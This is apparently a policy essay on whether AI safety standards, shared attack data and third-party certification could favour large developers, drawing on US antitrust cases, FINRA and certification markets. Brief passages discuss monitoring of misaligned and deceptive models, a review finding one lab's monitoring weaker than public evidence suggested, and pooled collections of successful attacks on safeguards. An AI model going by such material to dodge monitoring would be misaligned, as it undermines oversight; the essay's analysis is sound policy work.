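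Classifiers also need software to handle what they flag. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. ROOST maintains Osprey, a system from Discord that applies rules to platform activity, and Coop, a console for reviewing flagged cases. It also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community for people who use such models. Its budget is less than $7 million a year, which is little for a large laboratory but far more than most start-ups could spend on review software. ROOST is close to a commons, but its future depends on donors, some of whom compete with its users.

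### What an outside review found at Anthropic

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude has had an unusual amount of outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the event from measures that can stop an action, such as blocking classifiers and reviews of code changes. In monitoring after the event, automated filters remove false alarms and pass about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers, but the filters don't cover everything that agents do.

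METR reviewed the private version of that report in October and gave its findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

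The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, whereas it redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment. The review is also about models misbehaving, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is equally weak at catching customers who misuse them.

Even so, it is a reason to be careful about counting a private monitoring stack as an asset. If the stack is weaker than it looks, a rival may already have one as good without knowing it. A bank choosing between suppliers can't compare the two stacks and will probably choose by reputation. A reputation for safety can win customers whether or not the monitoring is good, but that commercial advantage would come from secrecy more than from data, and one bad incident or critical review could end it.

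Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence rests on companies' opaque judgement, and that companies don't yet make structured claims that outsiders could verify. Monitoring is a good place to start making such claims. An outside tester could plant a fixed set of simulated attacks in a developer's traffic and publish the share that the developer caught. A small developer whose monitoring works well could then prove it, which it can't do now.

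In a reply to critics reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's strong biological safeguards among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". He was defending his company's record, but the claim is believable because strict filters also block some legitimate biologists. He also says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. A developer has little commercial reason to keep knowledge to itself about a threat that costs it money, and Anthropic does publish some of what it finds in threat reports.

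### What frontier developers share with one another

The main channel for the rest is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's June testimony to an American congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). All the member firms had signed a sharing agreement by March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary.

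According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Flaws in models, including ways of getting past their safeguards.
- Threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model.
- Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking.

The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of successful attacks on safeguards. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and to build test sets for such requests. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

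Non-members were not part of this exchange in February, but the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are outside the Forum, as is every small start-up. Outside developers can read the Forum's public guidance but have no right to the attack collections. They also can't look up the exact terms, because the full agreement isn't public, according to a forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The commenter couldn't tell whether or how the members would enforce the agreement.

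An exchange limited to the largest companies can widen their lead over smaller ones. Suppose six members each see 10,000 attacks a year and pool them all. In the earlier illustration, the share of attacks each member misses falls only from 2.4% to 2.2%. An outsider with ten examples still misses 14.6%, but would also reach 2.2% if it could use the pool. Letting it in would do the members very little harm, at least in the quality of their own classifiers.

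They do have good reasons to be selective. A collection of working attacks is dangerous if it leaks, and a leak becomes more likely as more companies hold it. Some of what they share also concerns competitors. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business commentary that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to exchange signs that Chinese companies were copying their models through distillation. That may be justified self-defence, but the same channel now carries both warnings about public dangers and information that protects the members' market position. An outsider who was refused access couldn't easily tell whether the reason was safety or competition.

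The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage responsible sharing, including between industries and with governments. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a separate AI threat fusion centre, which would combine information about threats from many sources. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats involving AI agents. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

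A small developer can join a group of 120 more easily than a group of six, but members of the larger group will probably be more cautious about what they share. The Forum's members could partly avoid this problem by training a classifier on their pooled attacks and sharing only the classifier with outsiders. Outsiders would learn less than members about why something was dangerous, but they could block it without waiting a century to see their first example.

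## Who writes the safety standard

Shared tests and pooled warnings make safety work cheaper, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe enough. A company that helps write the definition can make it suit its own product and rule out a rival's. This happened in the United States with boilers in 1971 and with electrical wiring in 1980. Both disputes reached the Supreme Court, whose opinions describe in detail how it was done.

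### A letter about boilers

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel in time. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, sets requirements for these cutoffs in its boiler code. The code was formally advisory, but 46 states and nearly all Canadian provinces had adopted it.

McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for cutoffs for decades. In early 1971, Hydrolevel, a newcomer that sold a cutoff with a time delay, won over one of its important customers, Brooklyn Union Gas. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) recounts McDonnell & Miller's response.

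One of its vice presidents, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the two helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another of the company's vice presidents signed it. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as they did with all such questions. The procedures let him reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as "unofficial", and he did so. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

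According to the answer, a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. But a device with a delay can prevent this by reacting earlier. If a boiler loses a centimetre of water a minute and the delay lasts one minute, a cutoff that reacts two centimetres above the danger line stops the fuel with a centimetre to spare. The code required the fuel to stop by the time the water reached the line, which Hydrolevel's design could do. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that the design failed the code.

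Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee discussed the complaint, James had become its chairman. ASME confirmed in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the case in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the letter, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit itself, for salvage value.

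Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict against ASME, although ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. Five of them reasoned that the letter was damaging because Hardin appeared to speak for ASME, and that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. If ASME were liable only for what it had knowingly approved, they reasoned, it would have a reason not to look for abuse. They did not decide whether ASME would be liable for an official's honest interpretation with reasonable safety grounds. Justice Powell objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer could now cripple it. But ASME could easily have prevented this one by having someone without a stake in the market check the reply. The parties eventually settled for $4.75 million.

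### Two hundred and thirty new members

The second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association revises every three years. Many state and local governments copy the code into law, and many insurers and inspectors reject products that fall outside it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible and cheaper to install. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

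According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 to 390.

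If all 230 recruits voted, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164. The tactic worked because a simple majority could overrule the association's own panel. If the association had required two-thirds, the steel companies would have needed 780 votes to beat the same 390, and so would have had to recruit nearly 400 more people. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got around the rules but had not broken them, and let the vote stand.

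A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. Allied claimed immunity because American law protects companies that lobby the government, even for rules that hurt their competitors. This principle comes partly from Pennington, the coal-mining dispute that Oliver Williamson studied. Allied argued that the association was like a legislature because so many governments copied its code.

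The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body and some voters stood to profit from excluding a competitor. A company that takes part in such a decision can be liable for the harm the standard does in the market. The damages covered only that harm, not the losses that followed when governments wrote the code into law. Allied could still lobby those governments directly or present accurate safety evidence to the association.

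Allied may well have had such evidence. Scientists had reason to worry that burning plastic conduit could release toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury found that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but still found that it had unreasonably restrained competition. A company can therefore be sincerely concerned about safety and still act on that concern unlawfully.

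The Supreme Court ruled in the first newcomer's case eleven years after Hardin's letter, and in the second's eight years after the vote on conduit. By the second ruling, the association had accepted plastic conduit, for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. An AI company that had to wait even two years for a ruling would be several generations of models behind.

### When a standards body is easy to manipulate

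MacKie-Mason and Netz, in *Manipulating interface standards as an anticompetitive strategy*, give two conditions that together are sufficient for a group of companies to turn a standard against competitors:

- The group includes firms with enough market power to make the industry adopt the standard.
- It restricts membership and decision-making so that capable potential competitors have no effective say.

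A group in this position can write a member's patented technology into the standard, even if a free alternative would work as well, and then charge outsiders more than members. It can also withhold the details until its members have products ready. Suppose a new safety test takes 60 days to prepare for, and members learn its contents 90 days before publication. They can release a model on the day the standard is published, while an equally skilled outsider needs another 60 days.

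MacKie-Mason and Netz identified the one-way standard, in which a group inserts an extra component, a translator, between two products that need to communicate. The group publishes how to connect to one side of the translator and keeps the other side secret. In AI, a group could publish how any customer's software reports incidents to a safety monitor but keep secret how the monitor connects to a model. Anyone could then build the software, but only the group's members could build models that worked with the monitor.

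They suggest a milder remedy than giving every company a vote. All competent and interested firms would get the same information at the same time, which would remove the 60-day advantage in the example. This remedy would not have helped Indian Head, which knew exactly what the proposal contained but still lost the vote.

### The usual protections and where they failed

American private bodies had issued about 32,000 standards by the mid-1980s, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* in the conduit case. Most cause no such trouble, partly because of procedural rules. Alexander Okuliar, then a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, listed the main ones in a speech: openness to all interested parties, a balance of interests, no dominance by one group, written procedures and impartial appeals. Federal guidance on the government's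 use of private standards contains similar principles.

Balance means that makers, users and independent experts all have seats. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, has traditionally held that no single interest should have more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee. Balance protects a committee's decisions only if nobody can easily overturn them. In the conduit case, the expert panel approved plastic, but the steel companies were able to reverse the decision because the meeting that reviewed it was open to anyone who paid the fee.

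Consensus usually means general agreement, not unanimity, with an honest attempt to answer every objection. It protects newcomers from being outvoted without a hearing, but also lets established firms delay a standard. A Justice Department official complained in a speech that antitrust enforcers had paid too little attention to standards bodies that slow the adoption of disruptive inventions.

Appeals failed in both cases. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the subcommittee that James now chaired, and the board that heard Indian Head's appeal checked only whether anyone had broken a rule. An appeal is more useful when the people hearing it have no stake in the outcome and can examine whether the decision made technical sense.

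Standards bodies also ask members to disclose relevant patents and to license them for free or on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The computer-memory body JEDEC had a disclosure policy when the chip designer Rambus joined in 1992. According to its own documents, Rambus already believed that the memory JEDEC was standardising would infringe its patents. It disclosed little, left in 1996, amended its patent applications to cover the standard and then demanded royalties. The Federal Trade Commission ruled against Rambus in 2006, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008. An earlier court had found JEDEC's policy too vague to have clearly required Rambus to disclose more. Anyone in the industry could join JEDEC, so it did not meet MacKie-Mason and Netz's second condition. Their two conditions are therefore sufficient for manipulation but not necessary.

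The last protection is free access to the text. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four standards, mostly about toy safety. These were harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from a European standards body to support a law. A product that meets one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards body's income from sales. In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or stop standards bodies from selling them. ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose texts many European standards reproduce, soon went to court over how the Commission was applying the ruling.

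A standard can also protect competition by setting a result, which leaves rivals free to use different methods. The boiler code required that the fuel stop before the water fell too low, but in his letter Hardin interpreted this as requiring a particular design. For AI, "the developer must monitor all use" prescribes a method that a company selling access through its own servers can follow but an open-weight developer cannot. "No more than one in 1,000 simulated attacks may succeed" sets a result. An open-weight model might fail that too, because users can remove its safeguards, but then it would fail for a safety reason.

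### The plan for a Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing it before Amodei called on 12 September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on testing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation test the most powerful models before release.

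Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Certification could matter as much as the standards, since a developer may need an approved auditor to prove that it complies.

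The laboratories first wanted a body under federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that in late September they intended to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. They had considered several well-known people as chief executive but had not set out any enforcement powers for it.

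Only the three founders have a confirmed part in the plan. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum with them, are not founders, and neither are Mistral, Cohere or the Chinese open-weight developers. The founders are also the three leading laboratories, so they probably meet MacKie-Mason and Netz's first condition, especially if large customers or a government adopt their standards. Whether they meet the second depends on membership and voting rules they have not yet published.

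### What FINRA does and doesn't show

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. FINRA is private and its members pay for it, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. It can fine a firm or expel it from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The planned AI body would copy FINRA's private structure but, at least at first, would lack its legal backing and government oversight.

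Small firms lost much of their voting power when FINRA replaced NASD in 2007. NASD had let every member firm vote for all the elected seats on its board. FINRA's members vote by size instead: firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three governors, medium-sized firms elect one, and firms with at least 500 elect three. About nine in ten members are small and roughly one in twenty is large, although the large firms employ most of the brokers. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. Each member received $35,000 when the change took effect. One small firm sued, claiming that NASD had misled members before they voted on the change. It lost in 2011 because the courts held that NASD was immune when it acted as a regulator.

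In AI, giving the Standards Authority official status would strengthen public supervision, but it could also make it harder for an excluded rival to sue, because a self-regulator with legal powers may have immunity that Allied Tube did not get.

The number of FINRA member firms fell by about a third, from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. The financial crisis of 2008 closed some firms, falling commissions hurt others, and many brokers became investment advisers, whom FINRA doesn't supervise. There is no similar group of American brokers without a self-regulator to compare them with, so the decline doesn't establish that FINRA drove small brokers out. The membership count also doesn't show whether the remaining firms' profit margins rose. FINRA's record is hard to apply to AI, where a handful of companies lead and a rule that removes one developer could change the whole market.

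### The dispute over motives

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails. In a September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he said the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty and duties that went beyond the AI Act.

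Both companies have commercial reasons to object, since they would have to follow or publicly reject a standard written by stronger rivals. That doesn't make Gomez's questions less reasonable; Indian Head also had a commercial reason to complain.

In November, Amodei proposed new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

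Economic theory partly supports Sacks, because compulsory assessments and resident evaluators are largely fixed costs. The companies proposing such rules also know the most about satisfying them. If legislators adopted Anthropic's existing procedures, only its competitors would have to change how they work.

The laboratories reply that the dangers justify the rules, and parts of their record support this. They asked for federal oversight before they planned a private body, and Amodei's proposal would let the government stop his own company's training runs. The waiting period of up to 90 days could also remove much of an American leader's advantage over a Chinese company that American law doesn't bind, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule, unless it expected the government to restrict foreign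 models as well. Hassabis has defended industry funding on the grounds that a testing organisation needs a lot of computing power and has to pay enough to attract the best technical staff.

The conduit case suggests that a company's motives can't show whether its standard is fair to rivals. Allied believed some of what it said about fumes, but its tactics still harmed competition unreasonably. Amodei may be entirely sincere and still favour tests that Anthropic already runs, because he thinks they are the right ones. Outsiders can learn more by checking who votes on a standard, whether a rival can appeal and whether a different method can meet it.

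### What competitors may already agree on

American antitrust law lets competitors write safety standards together. Courts usually judge such agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. In their brief in the conduit case, the Justice Department and FTC noted that it is generally lawful to present accurate information about safety problems with a competitor's product. So AI developers can probably publish joint tests, pay for a shared benchmark and warn each other about attacks, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do. Each company can also decide on its own to delay a model.

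A joint decision to delay is riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to hold products back from customers. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of a society of professional engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was unsafe. AI laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous might face the same objection, however good their reasons.

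A 2004 law lets a standards body limit its liability to the actual damage if it notifies the authorities, so a loss like Indian Head's would cost it $3.8 million instead of $11.4 million. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. To qualify, the body must be open and balanced, work by consensus and offer appeals. This protection would give the Standards Authority a financial reason to adopt such procedures.

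### The bill from Senators Banks and Schiff

On 23 July 2026, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give AI companies more certainty. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and distillation. Google supports it, as do several AI safety groups. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes further than sharing warnings and would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

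- Companies could exchange information or assistance about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control over a model.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice.

In both cases, safety must be the exclusive purpose, and this requirement is the bill's best protection for rivals. The bill defines "exclusive" as leaving no more than an "insubstantial part" for other aims. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it met this test. Allied Tube would probably have failed, because it wanted to exclude a competitor as well as prevent a fire hazard.

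Other protections are weaker than the senators suggest. Banks's office describes a ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct, but in the text that ban explicitly covers only the exchange of information. It doesn't mention agreements to delay or limit AI, which are more likely to exclude a competitor. A court might still find that safety wasn't a boycott's only purpose, but the competitor would have to sue to find out.

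The rival might also not know what had happened. Suppose three laboratories agreed not to release a model, or let a partner release one, until it passed a particular biology test. They would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so a small developer that depended on one of those partners would see only that its launch had stopped. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies couldn't prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

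The bill also gives nobody a right to join. Six companies could lawfully pool their attack data and exclude everyone else, as the Forum largely does now. Congress could fix much of this by applying the ban on boycotts to both kinds of cooperation and requiring a public summary of each notice. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026). The House version has nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, as listed in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

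### Europe's slower committee

The EU has asked two established bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, to write standards for its AI Act. National standards bodies send delegates to the committee, and companies, universities and public agencies usually take part through their national body. The EU also helps fund organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, which can join the discussions but not vote.

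Companies still supply most of the committee's members. In a January 2025 report, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. This is well above the American guideline of at most one-third for any single interest, though the comparison is rough because the 55% combines firms that sell AI, buy it or advise on it. Participation is expensive for a start-up. If an expert costs €150,000 a year, one day a week of committee work comes to €120,000 over four years.

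The committee is also late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The first public draft, on quality management, came out for comment only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and agreed to skip the final vote on texts that had passed the earlier one. They hoped to have the standards ready by late 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Had the duties applied before the standards were finished, small companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply, while large ones could have paid lawyers to do it.

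National bodies sell the texts, often for €50 to €250 each, and the same standard can cost several times more in one country than in another. Ten texts at €200 each would cost €2,000, or 0.5% of the €400,000 estimate for a quality management system. The price is a small barrier for a developer but a larger one for a student, journalist or volunteer who wants to check the rules. One standard may also refer to others that the reader has to buy. Since the 2024 ruling, people can request harmonised standards from the Commission, but this is less convenient than a free download.

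The table compares the two bodies on the protections described earlier.

| Protection | Standards Authority, as planned | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Three founders, no published entry rules | Through national bodies |
| Balance | All founders are leading developers | Many interests, but companies and consultancies supply over half the members |
| Consensus | No published voting rules | Public comment and national votes, with a shortcut for late drafts |
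| Appeals | None published | Formal procedure |
| Patents | No published policy | Disclosure and fair licensing |
| Free text | Not yet decided publicly | Mostly sold, with access on request for harmonised standards |
| Government role | None at launch | The Commission requests and assesses the standards |

The gaps in the middle column are partly because the Standards Authority does not exist yet, and it could still adopt good rules. The two bodies also cover different subjects, since JTC 21's current standards mainly address high-risk uses rather than the dangers of frontier models.

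The EU used a quicker method for frontier models. Independent experts wrote its code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and anyone can read it for free. Developers could criticise the drafts but did not vote on them, so recruiting 230 friendly members would have achieved little. The experts relied on the companies for much of the technical knowledge they needed, and Meta's refusal to sign shows that companies may reject a code even when independent experts write it. Still, the Standards Authority could copy this arrangement by letting its founders pay for the work and supply evidence while people without a stake in any developer make the final decisions.

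## Who may test and certify

A developer can fully meet an open standard and still be unable to sell its model, because customers and regulators often want proof from a third party. If only one organisation may supply that proof, it controls the price and the waiting time. If a start-up expected to earn $10 million from a model it couldn't sell without a certificate, a sole certifier could charge it almost that much. If five certifiers competed for the work, the price would be close to the cost of the testing. The planned Standards Authority would certify auditors as well as write standards, so its founders could influence who supplies the proof.

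American regulators have dealt with this problem for workplace equipment, bonds and toys by letting many organisations qualify, but the benefit to newcomers and small firms varied widely.

### Workplace equipment: from two laboratories to about twenty

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use only approved versions of certain equipment, including many electrical products. Its early rules named Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual as examples of laboratories that could give this approval. Other laboratories could run the same tests, but a manufacturer had little reason to hire one whose approval an inspector might reject. MET Laboratories, a small competitor in Baltimore, sued the government. In April 1988, OSHA issued a rule that ended the two laboratories' special position and let any other laboratory apply for recognition.

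An applicant must show that it has the staff and equipment to run the tests, and that it inspects factories to check whether later products match the one it tested. It must also handle complaints fairly and be independent of both the manufacturers and the employers who use the products. UL and Factory Mutual kept their status for five years and then had to qualify under the same rule. MET became the first newcomer in 1989.

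OSHA now recognises about 20 laboratories and treats their marks as equivalent, so a manufacturer can ask several for a quote. UL's mark is still the best known, and some buyers and local inspectors were slow to accept the others. A non-profit affiliated with UL writes many of the standards that UL's competitors test against. This has hurt competition less than it might have, because the standards are detailed enough for another laboratory to apply without UL's help.

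The weakness of OSHA's system is that it would be far too slow for AI. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular standards and sites, and an application can take years.

### Credit ratings: ten agencies and the same three leaders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, makes brokers hold capital against losses. In 1975 it let them hold less against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. At first only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch qualified, and the SEC's rules never defined what another agency had to do to join them. An agency needed wide recognition to qualify, but few investors would pay attention to ratings that didn't count under the rule. SEC staff admitted four more agencies by the early 1990s. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the total to three again.

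The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this informal approval with registration. An agency could normally register if it had been in business for three years and if ten large investors certified that they used its ratings. The SEC had 90 days to accept the application or start proceedings to refuse it. The number of registered agencies soon rose to about ten and has stayed near there.

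The newcomers won little of the market. According to the SEC's annual reports, the three old agencies held roughly 98% of outstanding ratings in the first years of the new law and about 95% in the early 2020s. Smaller agencies did better in newly issued asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans, probably because the 2008 financial crisis had damaged the large agencies' reputation there.

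Registration removed the legal barrier for new rating agencies, but investors still relied on the large ones. Many funds have rules that name the large agencies, so a company that paid a newcomer for a rating often had to pay Moody's or Standard & Poor's as well. Similarly, after the GDPR, websites kept Google and dropped its smaller competitors.

More competition can also make ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the period from the mid-1990s to 2006, when Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies gave more favourable ratings where Fitch was stronger, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating and chooses the agency, so an agency can win business by giving favourable ratings.

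### Toys: Mattel's laboratories and the small makers

In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. Makers of children's products must now send samples to an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The Commission generally accepts laboratories with the right international accreditation, and several hundred around the world have qualified.

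The law also lets a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Commission finds that it protects consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must be able to resist pressure from the company's managers and must report any attempt to influence a result. The Commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009, the same year it fined the company $2.3 million over lead paint. Mattel made enough toys to keep its own laboratories busy, while a small workshop had to pay an outside laboratory to test every design.

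Suppose a set of tests costs $500 per toy design. That adds $2.50 to the cost of each toy for a workshop that makes 200, but only a quarter of a cent for a large company that makes 200,000. Competition between laboratories can lower the $500, but the workshop will still pay a thousand times as much per toy as the large company.

Small makers campaigned for relief, and the Commission postponed enforcement of some testing requirements. In 2011 Congress created a category for "small batch" manufacturers, which have at most $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products and make at most 7,500 units of the product in question. They can skip outside testing for some requirements, although their products must still comply. They have to pay for outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint and small parts that could choke a child.

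| Market | Certifiers before | Certifiers after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace equipment | 2 named in the rules | About 20 | Manufacturers have a real choice, though UL's mark remains the best known |
| Credit ratings | 3 in 2000 | About 10 | The three old agencies still have about 95% of ratings |
| Children's products | No general duty to use one | Several hundred | Plenty of laboratories, but small makers needed an exemption |

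Opening up certification worked best where competent laboratories should all get the same result. The amount of lead in paint doesn't depend on who measures it, so a buyer has no reason to pay more for a famous laboratory. A credit rating, by contrast, is a judgement about the future, and investors can't easily check it until years later, so they rely on the agency's name.

AI audits involve both standard tests and judgment. Any competent laboratory could run a model on a cyber range like Zero Energy and count how often it succeeds. Deciding whether a developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive model takes more judgment, much like rating a bond. A government that accredits many testers can therefore expect them to compete on standard tests, but customers may still insist on one of two or three well-known auditors for the overall verdict.

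### Six signatures and a deadline

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House's December list has SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six.

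The signatories agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the monitoring. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until the companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place a month later, and each company also aims to hold its first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

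A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The auditor's task is vague. The White House said only that the auditor will "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could mean constant access to a company's systems or a few days with its documents.

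The accord is not a moat by itself, because a small developer doesn't have to follow it. But if a bank learns that OpenAI and Google have outside auditors, it may start asking every supplier to have one.

### What a serious audit requires

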